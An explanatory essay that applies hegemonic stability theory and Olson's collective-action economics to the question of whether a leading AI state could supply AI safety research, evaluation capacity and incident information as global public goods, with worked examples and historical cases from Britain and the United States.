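# Hegemonic provision of global public goods as a model for AI safety leadership

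## Hegemonic stability theory and its application to AI safety

Hegemonic stability theory is the view in international relations that the world order is most open and stable when one state is dominant. That state, the hegemon, supplies things that benefit every country but that few would pay for alone, such as an open market for imports during a slump and emergency credit during a financial panic. The theory grew out of economic history, and most of the debate about it concerns trade and money. In recent years, some scientists and policy researchers have described the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) in similar terms, as something that all countries would share and that each has reason to leave others to provide. If they are right, the states that lead in AI might be able to supply safety as, according to the theory, Britain and then the United States supplied economic stability.

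### Kindleberger's account of the 1930s

Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the idea behind hegemonic stability theory in *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973). He wanted to know why the slump that began in 1929 spread so far and lasted so long. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had blamed American monetary policy, but Kindleberger thought that explanation too narrow. He argued that the world economy no longer had a country to stabilize it. Britain had done so in the nineteenth century and up to 1913, but in 1929, he wrote, "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't". Britain no longer had the resources after the First World War, and the United States had them but did not take over the task.

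*New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939* (Eichengreen and DeLong, 2012) retells the banking crisis of 1931, which is at the centre of Kindleberger's book. The crisis began in Vienna, a fairly minor financial centre. German banks held deposits there, so it spread to Berlin. London merchant banks had lent to German banks and firms to finance their foreign trade, so it spread to London, and then to New York. Fear spread too, because once a big Viennese bank had failed, investors could not tell which other banks were in the same state. On Kindleberger's account, a large lender acting early could have contained the crisis, but none came forward.

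A similar series of defensive measures reduced trade. Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, dates the sharpest closure from the US Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930. Britain raised its own tariffs in 1931 and gave up free trade altogether at the Ottawa Conference of 1932, while Germany and Japan built trading blocs in their spheres of influence. Each government was protecting its own producers, but Kindleberger argued that every country lost when all of them did this.

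He named three things that a stabilizing country would have had to do:

- keep a fairly open market for distress goods, meaning goods that producers must sell at almost any price because demand elsewhere has collapsed;
- lend abroad for the long term and against the business cycle, so that borrowers do not lose their customers and their credit at the same moment;
- discount in a crisis, that is, advance cash against bills and other paper when ordinary lenders have stopped.

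In the 1986 revised edition, Kindleberger added two more functions: keeping exchange rates fairly stable and coordinating national economic policies. The stabilizer loses from this role, because cheap imports hurt its own producers and the people it lends to in a panic may never repay. Kindleberger accepted that the leading country would carry more than its share while others benefited for free. Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, a history of the theory, connects this outlook with Kindleberger's time at the US State Department, where in 1947 he helped write the proposal behind the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Western Europe. Kindleberger's biographer Perry Mehrling similarly says, in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Meet the Man Who Helped Make the Dollar the World's Currency*, that Kindleberger regarded the dollar system as a public good that the United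 States could and should provide, and had no interest in it as a source of American power.

### From leadership to hegemony

Kindleberger preferred to speak of leadership, which he distinguished from dominance. The political scientists who took up his idea in the 1970s were more interested in power, because the United States seemed to be losing it. By Cohen's figures, the country produced a third of the world's output in 1950 and less than a quarter twenty-five years later. In 1971 it stopped exchanging dollars for gold, and the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates collapsed. The decline later proved much smaller than it had looked, but at the time many scholars wanted to know what happens to an open world economy when its leading state weakens.

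Robert Gilpin argued in 1975 that a liberal world economy needs a power to manage it, and that dominant states do so for their own ends. In *The Political Economy of International Relations* (1987), he linked the great eras of economic interdependence to the unchallenged supremacy of Britain and later the United States, and said that trade conflicts grew as rivals caught up.

Stephen Krasner explained why a hegemon would favor open trade. A state much larger and more advanced than its partners earns more under open trade, and it grows faster as long as its lead is widening. It also gains political leverage, because a return to closed borders would hurt it less than any other state. It can persuade other states to open by giving them access to its home market, or pressure them by withholding grants or competing ruinously with their exports in third countries. Krasner concluded that openness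 is most likely while a hegemon is still rising. He also argued that openness harms a large state in the longer run by giving competitors the knowledge to build their own industries, unless that state stays ahead technologically.

The theory got its name only in 1980, when Robert Keohane coined "hegemonic stability" in a paper. He used it for the claim that strong international regimes, with fairly precise rules that states mostly obey, depend on the dominance of a single country. Keohane did not accept the claim, and in *After Hegemony* (1984) he argued that several states acting together could also sustain such regimes. Historical tests have given the theory only partial support.

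By 1980 the theory had two versions, which Duncan Snidal later labelled benevolent and coercive. A benevolent hegemon pays for the public good, while a coercive one makes others pay for it. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, notes that under coercion the benefits may go mostly or even entirely to the hegemon. Kindleberger favoured the benevolent version and seems to have disliked what became of his idea. In the 1990s he and F. Taylor Ostrander wrote an essay on the West German monetary reform of 1948, which Meardon (2014), in *On Kindleberger and hegemony*, reads as an effort to reclaim the theory from the scholars who had developed it.

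### Hegemons, public goods and free riders

Eichengreen also defines a hegemon as a country whose market power significantly exceeds that of all rivals. A country has market power if it is large enough to influence prices and quantities. The definition can be applied to other subjects by replacing "market power" with "power in a given field", so a state can be a hegemon in one field and an ordinary power in another.

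In Kindleberger's version of the theory, the hegemon supplies a public good. Economists classify goods by whether a supplier can keep outsiders from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. The international examples in the table come from Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

| Type of good | Can a supplier keep outsiders from using it? | Does use leave less for others? | Everyday example | International example |
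|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | A loaf of bread | An oil reserve that crosses a border |
| Club good | Yes | No | A subscription television channel | A satellite network |
| Common good | No | Yes | A pasture open to the whole village | Fish stocks in the ocean |
| Public good | No | No | Street lighting | A stable climate |

A public good is global if it reaches all countries. A free rider benefits from a good without contributing to it, as when a country leaves others to cut their emissions. Because free riders cannot be excluded, everyone has a reason to wait for others to contribute, and the good ends up scarce or missing. A hegemon, or dominant state, can solve this problem. If it gains enough from the good, it will provide it regardless of what other states do.

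The stability Kindleberger described fits the definition of a public good better than the functions that produce it. A country can close its market to one exporter while leaving it open to another, and it can refuse a loan, but it cannot stop other countries from benefiting when a panic ends. The same distinction matters for AI, because safer AI may benefit everyone even while somebody controls the computers and experts needed to make it safer.

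### Frontier AI and three candidate goods

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Blomquist and colleagues use a definition of AI safety that covers measures and mechanisms to prevent accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences from AI systems. These consequences include present harms, such as bias and privacy breaches, and longer-term risks to human agency. AI safety is too broad to test against hegemonic stability theory, so it helps to consider three narrower goods that a leading state might supply.

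Safety research is the study of how to make AI systems reliable and controllable. One branch is interpretability, the attempt to find out what goes on inside a model. Safety research mainly produces knowledge, which any number of people can use at once, and researchers have usually published it openly.

Evaluation capacity is the tools, staff, computing power and model access that a government or company needs to test what an AI system can and will do. Several governments have created institutes to do this testing. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists the European Commission and members from nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, as founding members, but does not list China.

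Incident information means reports of harms, near misses and weaknesses found in AI systems or through them. A developer that learns how a rival's system failed can look for the same fault in its own. The report is as useful to the second reader as to the first, but the company that files it may be harmed by the disclosure.

The leading AI states, defined as those that host the developers of the most capable models, are the United States and, in second place, China as of late 2026. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest publicly available models. Chinese developers trail them by some months but make the best models that anyone can download and run. It is debatable whether such a short lead amounts to hegemony.

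It also matters that private companies hold the American lead in AI. A nineteenth-century British government could open its own ports, but an American president who wants to share a frontier model with foreign testers needs the developer's cooperation or a legal power to compel it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* treats whether firms or the state should govern AI as unsettled in the United States, while in China the Communist Party is clearly in command. It ends by forecasting that the United States will probably keep its lead if Washington maintains good relations with the companies.

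### AI safety as a global public good

The best-known statement that AI safety is a global public good came from the third meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. Participants at the meeting, held in Venice in September 2024, included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the three days centred on how to enforce "red lines" for AI development drawn at an earlier meeting.

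IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) warns that loss of human control over AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for everyone. Gardels (2024) reprints its recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Because the risks are global, the statement calls on states to create an international body that would bring national safety authorities together and ensure that states adopt minimum preparations, including model registration, disclosure and "tripwires", or agreed warning signs. It says that experts and the safety authorities should establish incident reporting and contingency plans, and that developers should have to show their own governments that a system will not cross the red lines. Above a certain level of capability, developers would do this with a "safety case", a reasoned demonstration that the probability of harm is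 low, and independent auditors would check their claims. The statement also proposes funds for independent research on safety and verification, which should grow to equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

This plan has no hegemon. States, philanthropists and companies would all pay into the funds, and the central body would be international. However, the scientists also suggested that states might make access to their markets conditional on compliance with global standards. This recalls Krasner, because the threat is effective only when the market is large.

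The phrase was already in use in China, where the report *AI Safety as Global Public Goods* appeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, two months before Venice. Blomquist and colleagues mention it in their own report, which the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative published with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI in March 2025. Theirs is the most careful treatment of the idea. They argue that markets will supply too little safety, because a company bears the cost of its precautions and captures only part of the benefit. They also warn that calling safety a global public good could make it seem everybody's responsibility, so that the few states and developers able to provide it feel less responsible.

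The same report comes closest to a comparison with hegemony. The economist Mancur Olson, whose work on collective action underlies much of this literature, called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a public good to pay for all of it. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might contribute to AI safety in this way while acting independently, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests and preserve their technological lead. They add that such uncoordinated decisions could speed up a race between the powers and reduce the amount of safety the world gets.

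That passage is a single paragraph and does not mention Kindleberger or the theory that came from him. *Competing powers and global leadership in the 21st century* does discuss hegemony, presenting the United States and China as "dual hegemons", but the goods it covers are those that encourage trade and investment. No single author seems to have made the full comparison between hegemonic provision and leadership in AI safety.

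### The proposal as an argument

Put together from these pieces, the case for the comparison runs as follows:

1. Safety research, evaluation capacity and incident information are global public goods.
2. A leading AI state gains enough from these goods to supply them even if other states contribute little or nothing.
3. Past hegemons did the like: Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945 supplied open markets, capital and emergency credit to the world economy.
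4. At least one leading AI state has both the means and the will to supply the three goods.
5. The supply leaves other states better off and free to make their own decisions.

On this argument, a leading AI state can provide leadership in AI safety, roughly in Kindleberger's sense, by supplying these goods to everyone.

The Venice scientists and Blomquist and colleagues give some support to the claim that the goods are public, but their argument is strongest for safety itself and for published knowledge. Computing power and skilled staff are scarce, and whoever has them can withhold them. If the leader reserves its testing tools for friendly states, those tools are a club good, and the leader can set the terms of admission. A state that must accept those terms to test the AI systems its own citizens use is not free in the sense the argument requires. The claim that other states remain free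 therefore depends largely on the goods being public.

A leader gains enough to justify funding AI safety only if the harm it expects to avoid at home exceeds its spending plus any advantage a rival draws from what the leader gives away. Krasner's worry about openness applies here with some force, because a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful.

The theory's premise includes both the means and the will to lead because the United States had the means in 1929 but not the will. In Kindleberger's account, the richest country in the world stood by through a crisis that ruined its own banks and farmers, although stopping it was in its interest. This precedent counts against assuming that a capable country will lead.

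## Why a dominant state might pay for what everyone enjoys

Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, trace Kindleberger's case for a single stabilizer to the size of states. A small or medium-sized country knows that its contribution will hardly change the chance that the world gets stability, whereas a hegemon's contribution is large enough to determine the outcome by itself. Kindleberger took this idea from Olson's theory of groups.

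### Olson's privileged group

Suppose a safety programme costs 100 and is worth 200 to the world. If twenty states share the benefit equally, each gains 10. No state will spend 100 to gain 10, so the programme does not happen, even though it is worth twice what it costs. The states could agree to pay 5 each, which would leave each better off by 5. But each would do even better if only the other nineteen paid, and there is no world government to make it keep its promise.

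Now suppose one state receives 60% of the benefit. It gains 120, so it can pay the whole 100 itself and come out 20 ahead. The other nineteen states receive 80 between them and pay nothing. Olson called this kind of group "privileged" and thought it would probably get the public good without any agreement or organization.

In general, a state will pay alone if its share of the benefit is larger than the cost divided by the total benefit. Here the cost is half the benefit, so the state needs a share of more than one half. If the programme were worth 2,000 to the world, a share of just over 5% would be enough. A group can therefore be privileged without a hegemon if the good costs little relative to its total benefit.

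Olson also described intermediate groups, in which no member gains enough to pay alone but a few could do so together. He thought nobody in a very large group would contribute without a reward or punishment aimed at the individual member.

The economist Scott Barrett applies the rule to states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). His example is the polio vaccine. The United States stood to gain more from a vaccine than it would cost to develop one, and both main vaccines came out of American research funded by a private charity. The rest of the world now uses them too. No rich country has much to gain from vaccines for tropical diseases, however. By an estimate for 2000 that Barrett cites, the world's poorest people carried 90% of the burden of disease, but research on their illnesses got about 10% of the money. A leading AI state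 would probably also pay for protection against the dangers it faces itself, and other countries would benefit to the extent that they face the same dangers.

Even a state that clearly gains enough to justify the cost may not pay. Eradicating smallpox saved the United States about $150 million a year, by the figures in Barrett's chapter, because Americans no longer needed vaccination. International aid to the campaign totaled $98 million over about ten years, so the United States could have paid all of it and recovered the money in eight months. Instead, the World Health Assembly voted to oblige member states to provide about a third of the aid. Barrett calls the voluntary contributions "miserly", and the campaign nearly failed.

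Several other rich countries probably also gained enough from the end of smallpox to pay for the campaign, and that may have been part of the trouble. Olson acknowledged that a privileged group can fail to get a public good if more than one member could afford it and each holds back, expecting another to pay. He did not expect the members to keep making this mistake forever.

Olson's rule is also hard to apply to a hegemon because it concerns a state's share of the benefit, whereas a hegemon is defined by its power. In trade the two went together, because the largest trading economy had the most to gain from open markets. In AI they may not, because the country that builds the best models will not necessarily suffer most of the harm when one of them fails. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and roughly a quarter of its output. If its share of the benefit from AI safety is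 close to either figure, it falls well short of the 60% in the example.

Power still helps, because it lowers the cost. A state that already has the researchers, computers and models may be able to spend 100 on a programme that would cost another state 300. The benefit could also be very large compared with the cost. If safety work has a fair chance of preventing a catastrophe, a state that receives only a quarter of the benefit has more than enough reason to pay for all of the work. Whether the United States is in this position depends on how likely such a catastrophe is and how much the work would reduce the risk, and experts disagree widely about both.

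### How much the leader supplies

Governments can do most kinds of safety work in larger or smaller amounts, so a leader that decides to pay must also decide how much to buy. Suppose g units of work cost g and are worth 40√g to the world. Because of the square root, each additional unit is worth less than the one before.

An extra unit is worth 20/√g to the world and costs 1. More units are worth buying until the two are equal, at √g = 20, so the best amount for the world is 400.

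A leader that receives a share s of the benefit counts only that share. An extra unit is worth 20s/√g to it, which falls to the unit's cost of 1 when g reaches 400s², so the leader stops there. With a share of 0.6, it buys 144 units, a little more than a third of the best amount. Another unit would be worth 1.67 to the world but only 1 to the leader, so the leader has no reason to buy it.

| Leader's share of the benefit | Units supplied (and their cost) | Benefit to the world | World's net gain |
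|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 80 | 76 |
| 25% | 25 | 200 | 175 |
| 60% | 144 | 480 | 336 |
| 100% | 400 | 800 | 400 |

The world's loss is proportionally smaller than the shortfall in supply. A leader with 60% of the benefit supplies 36% of the best amount, but the world gets 84% of the greatest possible net gain, because the early units are the most valuable. A leader with a quarter of the benefit supplies only one sixteenth of the best amount, and the world gets less than half of the possible gain. These proportions depend on the formula. If most of the benefit came only after a great deal of work, as it might with a hard scientific problem, a leader that stopped early would achieve very little.

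The small states add nothing to this. A state with a tenth of the benefit would buy 4 units if nobody else bought any. Once the leader has bought 144, another unit is worth only about 0.17 to that state but costs 1. If the small state contributed 10 units out of goodwill, the leader would buy only 134, and the total would still be 144.

In the example, the leader pays 144 and ends up 144 better off, while the other states pay nothing and gain 192 in total. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones and meant only that some members paid out of proportion to what they received. Critics of hegemony usually worry about the opposite, that the supplier harms the states it claims to serve.

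### Getting others to contribute

A leader in this position might threaten to supply less unless the others pay something. Olson doubted the threat would work, because the leader values the good more than anyone else and would lose the most by carrying it out. However, he was thinking mainly of states that make a single, independent decision. States that deal with each other repeatedly can reward and punish past behaviour.

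*Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008) models this situation. In each period, the hegemon names a group of contributing states and demands the same effort from each. If a member does less, the group stops producing the good for a fixed time and then resumes cooperation. During the suspension, every state goes without the good, including those that never contributed. The model doesn't cover Olson's privileged group, because even the hegemon would lose by providing the good alone, but it does show what a somewhat weaker leader could get from others.

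The required effort is equally burdensome for every member, but a small state's effort produces less of the good. So the more effort the hegemon demands, the larger a state must be for joining to be worthwhile. Stone and colleagues simulated thousands of worlds with states of different sizes. On average, larger hegemons demanded more effort from a smaller group. In worlds made up mostly of small states, the largest hegemon demanded nearly 60% more effort than the smallest, and the combined size of the contributing states was about a quarter lower.

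In the model, a smaller leader was more inclined to build a broad group that contributed little and to let everyone enjoy the results. This conflicts with the expectation that a strong leader will supply goods to the whole world. Applied to AI, the result suggests that a dominant state would seek demanding safety commitments from a few advanced countries and might leave the rest outside. This is at most a tendency, because the model is abstract and its results vary with the sizes of the states. Stone and colleagues themselves consider hegemonic stability theory "rather thoroughly discredited", although they think that the distribution of power obviously affects how states cooperate.

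### Sum, weakest link and best shot

The calculations so far assume that contributions add up, so that a unit from one state is as good as a unit from another. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the level of the good may instead equal the smallest contribution (a weakest-link good) or the largest (a best-shot good). Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where X is the amount everyone gets and xᵢ is member i's contribution. The rule for a best-shot good uses the maximum instead of the minimum.

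A dyke around a low-lying island is a simple case of the weakest link. If each family maintains its own stretch, the sea comes in at the lowest one, so building any other stretch higher makes nobody safer.

Suppose three states have safety levels of 9, 9 and 2, and the leader is one of the two at 9. The table compares what happens if the leader raises its safety level by one with what happens if the laggard does.

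| How contributions combine | Starting level | Leader goes from 9 to 10 | Laggard goes from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Best shot | 9 | 10 | 9 |

A hegemon is well placed to provide best-shot goods, which depend on the single most successful effort. The Resources article *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives the example of an asteroid that will strike the Earth in 25 years. One successful deflection would save everyone, and a single country would have good reason to pay for it, so the only real doubt is whether the technology would work. Reducing greenhouse gases depends instead on countries' combined efforts, so a leader can begin the work but cannot complete it alone. When the article appeared, the United States and China, the two largest emitters, were each responsible for no more than a quarter of global emissions.

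Smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because the disease could spread again from any country where it survived. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and health workers had to isolate the patient and vaccinate the people he had met. Somalia's government could help then, but it collapsed in 1991, and the article in Resources suggests that eradication would probably have failed if the world had attempted it later. Even a rich country that pays for the vaccine cannot easily provide another country with a working state.

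A leader that wants more of a weakest-link good has to help the laggard or compel it. Suppose raising the laggard's contribution from 2 to 3 costs 5 and is worth 3 to the laggard and 20 to the leader. The laggard will not do it alone, because it would lose 2. The leader could pay the full cost and still gain 15. It could also threaten to withdraw trade or aid that the laggard values at more than 2, which would cost the leader nothing if the laggard gave way. Snidal distinguishes a benevolent hegemon, which would pay here, from a coercive one, which would threaten. The threat costs the leader less, which is a reason to doubt that benevolence would last.

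States have combined the two methods. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, originally did little to win over developing countries, which had less to gain from it than rich ones. Under the 1990 amendments, as Barrett describes, rich countries covered developing countries' extra costs of complying, while countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. Ozone protection depends on total emissions rather than on the weakest participant, but the same mixture of payment and pressure could bring a weak link up to standard.

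Free riding also differs between the three cases. With a weakest-link good, a state that contributes too little lowers the level for everyone, including itself, so it gains little by leaving the work to others. With a best-shot good, any effort smaller than the largest is wasted, so nearly every state has reason to free ride. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with participants who contributed one after another. As they expected, free riding was least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule.

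This result is less discouraging for best-shot goods, because the free riding of other states does no harm if one state makes a large enough effort. But the leader may stop too soon, since it still counts only its own share of the benefit. For weakest-link goods, states that want the good tend to match one another's contributions, and supply breaks down when a state cannot contribute or does not care. The leader then gains nothing by spending more on its own contribution.

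### Applying the three types to AI

Blomquist and colleagues find examples of all three types of public good in AI safety. Fundamental advances, such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) and techniques that make models robust, are best-shot goods. For these, they recommend concentrating resources on the main technical problems and then distributing the solutions. Common standards for assessing safety require joint efforts, because developers might otherwise move to countries with lighter rules. Basic safety and monitoring are weakest-link goods. Every country that develops or deploys AI would need them, since an unsafe system in one place could endanger people elsewhere.

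If this division is right, a leading state could supply the breakthroughs by itself but only contribute to the rest. Even a breakthrough brings little safety until developers use it. Discovering a method may be a best-shot problem, but getting everyone to adopt it resembles a weakest-link problem. In the example with levels of 9, 9 and 2, the leader's laboratories might discover how to reach 10 while the careless developer remained at 2.

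The weakest-link rule is probably too strict for AI, because a careless developer with a weak model can do much less damage than one with a frontier model. The developers that matter most are the few whose systems could cause great harm. A leader may be able to reach them, especially if most of them work on its own territory, but their number could grow. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that better algorithms keep lowering the resources needed for dangerous capabilities, and that models anyone can download have already spread some of the potential for harm. Export controls on computing hardware therefore delay the danger but cannot contain it permanently.

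The same paper proposes that democracies form a coalition and admit AI services to their markets only if the suppliers can prove that they meet safety standards. This could compel laggards to comply, especially if the coalition included the largest markets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also prefers coalitions, on the grounds that the risks are global, and calls for sharing information even among competitors where necessary. A coalition could still have a leader, but both proposals count against the idea that one state could supply AI safety as a whole, rather than some of the research behind it.

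Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might act as a privileged group. Of the three types, this is most plausible for research, where one state's discovery can serve everyone. Their warning about a race matters most for standards that a great power enforces in its own interest, because a rival may see these as an attempt to hold it back and respond by developing AI faster. The leader then has less time for safety too. Its programme might still be worth 200 to the world, but if the faster race did 150 worth of damage, the world would gain only 50, less than the 100 the programme cost.

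### Relative gains

Olson's calculation counts only the leader's own gains, but states also care about relative gains, meaning how they do compared with a rival. Suppose the programme still costs the leader 100 and brings it 120, but sharing the results would help a rival catch up. If the leader values that lost advantage at 30, its net gain is 120 − 100 − 30 = −10, so it withholds the results. Sharing safety research can help a rival catch up because the research overlaps with work that makes models more capable.

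The leader might still run the programme for itself. If it would get the full 120 by using the results at home, it can keep them secret and gain 20. But part of the 120 may depend on safer systems abroad, since an accident in another country could harm the leader too. If 70 of the 120 comes from abroad, a secret programme brings in only 50 and costs 100. The leader would then lose by sharing the results and lose more by keeping them secret, so it would not run the programme.

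This matters less when the danger is greater. No government would let an asteroid strike its own territory because deflecting it would also save a rival. If the leader expected the safety programme to bring it 1,000, a loss of 30 would hardly matter. So a government that takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously should be more willing to share safety research than one that doubts them, even if both are equally worried about the rival.

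Safety measures can also reduce a state's lead even if it shares nothing. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) observes that many parties benefit from preparation for AI emergencies, while the burden falls on those who must slow development, limit deployment or pay for standby capacity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that countries may have to choose between advancing their own AI and adopting safety measures that slow it down, particularly when they think other countries are not adopting such measures.

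*Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats the AI race between states as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. Each state checks its AI systems less to preserve its relative capability. If both do so, neither gains an advantage and both are less safe. A leader that shares safety research without conditions does not solve this problem, because its rival can accept the research and still refuse to slow down.

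Webb and Krasner use relative gains to separate two versions of hegemonic stability theory. In the collective-goods version, which is Kindleberger's, all countries would benefit from an open and stable economy, but each wants others to pay for it. In the security version, which Gilpin and Krasner emphasized, some countries may find an open economy unacceptable even if it makes every country richer, because it strengthens a rival. A hegemon can accept openness because its lead is large enough that the gains of others do not threaten it. This distinction differs from Snidal's distinction between benevolent and coercive hegemony, which concerns who pays for the good.

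In this example, the two versions can lead to different decisions. On the collective-goods version, the leader compares 120 with 100 and pays. On the security version, it also considers what it would lose to its rival, which depends on the size of its lead. A state decades ahead might put that loss near zero, while one some months ahead, as the United States is in AI, might put it well above 30. By this reasoning, a narrow lead makes a state less willing to share even if it has the means. Webb and Krasner complained that most of the debate up to 1989 had followed the collective-goods version and ignored this problem.

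Blomquist and colleagues expect the leading AI powers to resist sharing safety advances that they regard as strategic advantages. They suggest that an advanced country outside these rivalries could act as a "safety entrepreneur" and share its own work. But they note that the states with the most capable AI are competing with each other, so a country outside that competition would have fewer safety advances to share, even though it would risk less by sharing them.

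A leader may treat allies differently from rivals. According to Webb and Krasner, Krasner argued that the United States let Western Europe and Japan depart from free trade after 1945 to keep them in its sphere of influence. Their gains did not count against the United States as Soviet gains would have. A leading AI state following this policy would share safety research and testing with its allies on generous terms but withhold both from its main rival. For the United States, that would mean leaving out China, the other leading AI state and therefore the country where a weak link could do the most damage.

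## What the British and American cases show

The third premise of the case for AI leadership is that Britain and then the United States supplied the world economy with open markets, capital and emergency credit. Stone and colleagues point out that hegemonic stability theory began as a generalization from these two countries. If the two countries did not supply these goods, or if the world economy was stable for other reasons, the theory loses most of its evidence.

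### Britain before 1914

Under the gold standard, a country promised to exchange its money for a fixed weight of gold, which also fixed its exchange rate with every other country on the standard. Many accounts credit Britain with creating and running this system. Eichengreen examined this claim in 1987 and found it only partly true.

Britain officially adopted gold in 1821 and then remained nearly alone for half a century. Germany switched in 1871, and most countries that had used both gold and silver followed. They did so mainly because the price of silver in London fell by 15% between 1871 and 1881, after discoveries in Nevada and elsewhere. A country that kept coining silver risked inflation. The British example made gold the respectable alternative, especially for governments that hoped to borrow in London, but countries adapted the system to suit themselves. The central banks of France,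 Belgium and Switzerland, for instance, kept the right to redeem their notes in silver.

Britain had more influence over the daily running of the gold standard. When the Bank of England raised its interest rate, money flowed to London, and other central banks usually raised their rates too. John Maynard Keynes wrote that the Bank could almost have claimed to conduct "the international orchestra". But the European central banks could replace gold lost to London by drawing money from countries outside Europe, and those countries had no similar defence. Crises therefore fell mostly on the weaker members. Eichengreen concludes that the European centre as a whole was the hegemon, and that only the centre enjoyed the stability. On this reading, the gold standard did not supply a global public good.

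Britain did not reliably act as the emergency lender either. In the crises of 1873, 1890 and 1907, the Bank of England was more likely to borrow than to lend, and Paris was the obvious place to borrow from.

Britain kept its own market open to trade, but many other countries did not reciprocate. *Free trade, British hegemony and the international economic order* (1992) gives nominal tariffs on manufactured goods in 1902 as 131% in Russia, 71% in the United States, 32% in France and 25% in Germany. According to the article, the view of Britain as a supplier of public goods is quite recent. It goes back to Kindleberger, who was trying to explain the 1930s rather than the nineteenth century.

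### Bargaining at Bretton Woods

The United States was far more dominant in 1944, when the Allies met at Bretton Woods to design the post-war monetary system, but it still had to negotiate. Britain's negotiator, Keynes, proposed an international fund of $26 billion, which might have committed the United States to financing $23 billion of other countries' purchases. His American counterpart, Harry Dexter White, proposed $5 billion, with an American share of $2 billion. They settled on $8.8 billion and an American limit of $2.75 billion, so the United States got most of what it wanted on how much it would have to contribute.

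Britain won on other points. The Americans had wanted the new International Monetary Fund (IMF) to be able to veto changes in exchange rates, and to have countries give up currency controls within a year. The final agreement let a country devalue to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", which nobody defined, and keep controls on capital movements. Britain was exhausted by war and depended on American goods and loans, so Eichengreen finds these concessions hard to reconcile with simple versions of hegemonic stability theory. His explanation is that the United States also needed an agreement and, with the war still going on, had few other partners.

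Power had mattered even less at the Genoa conference of 1922. The United States sent no official delegation, and British proposals shaped the monetary system of the 1920s even though Britain was already in decline.

Stein argues in *The hegemon's dilemma* that a hegemon cannot create a liberal trading order through its own policy alone, because it needs followers and must make concessions to get them. The British and American orders both rested on lopsided bargains that let other countries discriminate against the hegemon.

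The years just after the Second World War are the best evidence for the premise. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave Europe $11.6 billion in Marshall Plan grants, and it accepted European and Japanese exports, even those promoted by special incentives. European governments could not have opened their economies so quickly without the aid, though some historians stress that Washington used it to extract concessions. Eichengreen thinks such cases are rare because the leader must be far stronger than its rivals. By the 1960s the United States no longer had that lead. After Britain devalued the pound in 1967, speculators attacked the dollar's gold price, and a pool of central banks sold $3 billion of gold to defend it. The United States supplied $2.2 billion of that gold.

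### Why a large state tolerates defection

Eichengreen also built a simple model of two countries with a fixed exchange rate. Either can devalue, which makes its exports cheaper and takes some output from the other. Every devaluation also disrupts the monetary system, which harms both countries in proportion to their size. One country moves first, and the other decides whether to retaliate with an equal devaluation.

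Suppose a devaluation moves 6 units of output and does 10 units of damage. Retaliation moves the 6 units back but does another 10 units of damage.

| Size of the two countries | Result if the second country does nothing | Result if the second country retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| Each is half the total | First +1, second −11 | First −10, second −10 |
| First is 10%, second is 90% | First +5, second −15 | First −2, second −18 |

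If the two countries are equal in size, the second loses 10 by retaliating against a devaluation and 11 by accepting it, so it retaliates. The first country expects this and doesn't devalue. If the second country is much larger, it loses 15 by accepting the devaluation and 18 by retaliating, so it accepts, and the small country gains 5 overall. The large country has no reason to devalue first, since it would gain 6 in output but bear 9 of the damage. A hegemon therefore stays in the system but has little reason to punish small states that leave. In this model, the system is most stable when countries are similar in size, the reverse of what hegemonic stability theory predicts.

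The large country could instead pay the small one anything between 5 and 15 not to devalue, and both would be better off. The larger it is, the more the large country prefers payment to punishment, which favours Snidal's benevolent version of the theory. In the earlier example of the laggard state, a threat looked better for the leader than a payment, but only because the threat worked and the leader never had to carry it out. Paying states to stay, however, gives them a reason to threaten to leave.

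The model covers a single round, and Eichengreen accepts that over many rounds a large country could build a reputation for retaliating. He also accepts that small countries may depend so heavily on trade that instability hurts them more than the model assumes.

### How stabilizing can wear down the stabilizer

In 1947 the economist Robert Triffin saw a flaw in the Bretton Woods system. The United States had promised to give foreign governments gold for their dollars at $35 an ounce. As the world economy grew, governments needed larger reserves, and because mines could not produce gold fast enough, governments held more dollars. The system needed these additional dollars, but each one was another claim on the same stock of gold. In 1949 American gold was worth six times the dollars that foreign governments held. From 1965 those governments held more dollars than the gold was worth, and the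 promise became steadily harder to believe.

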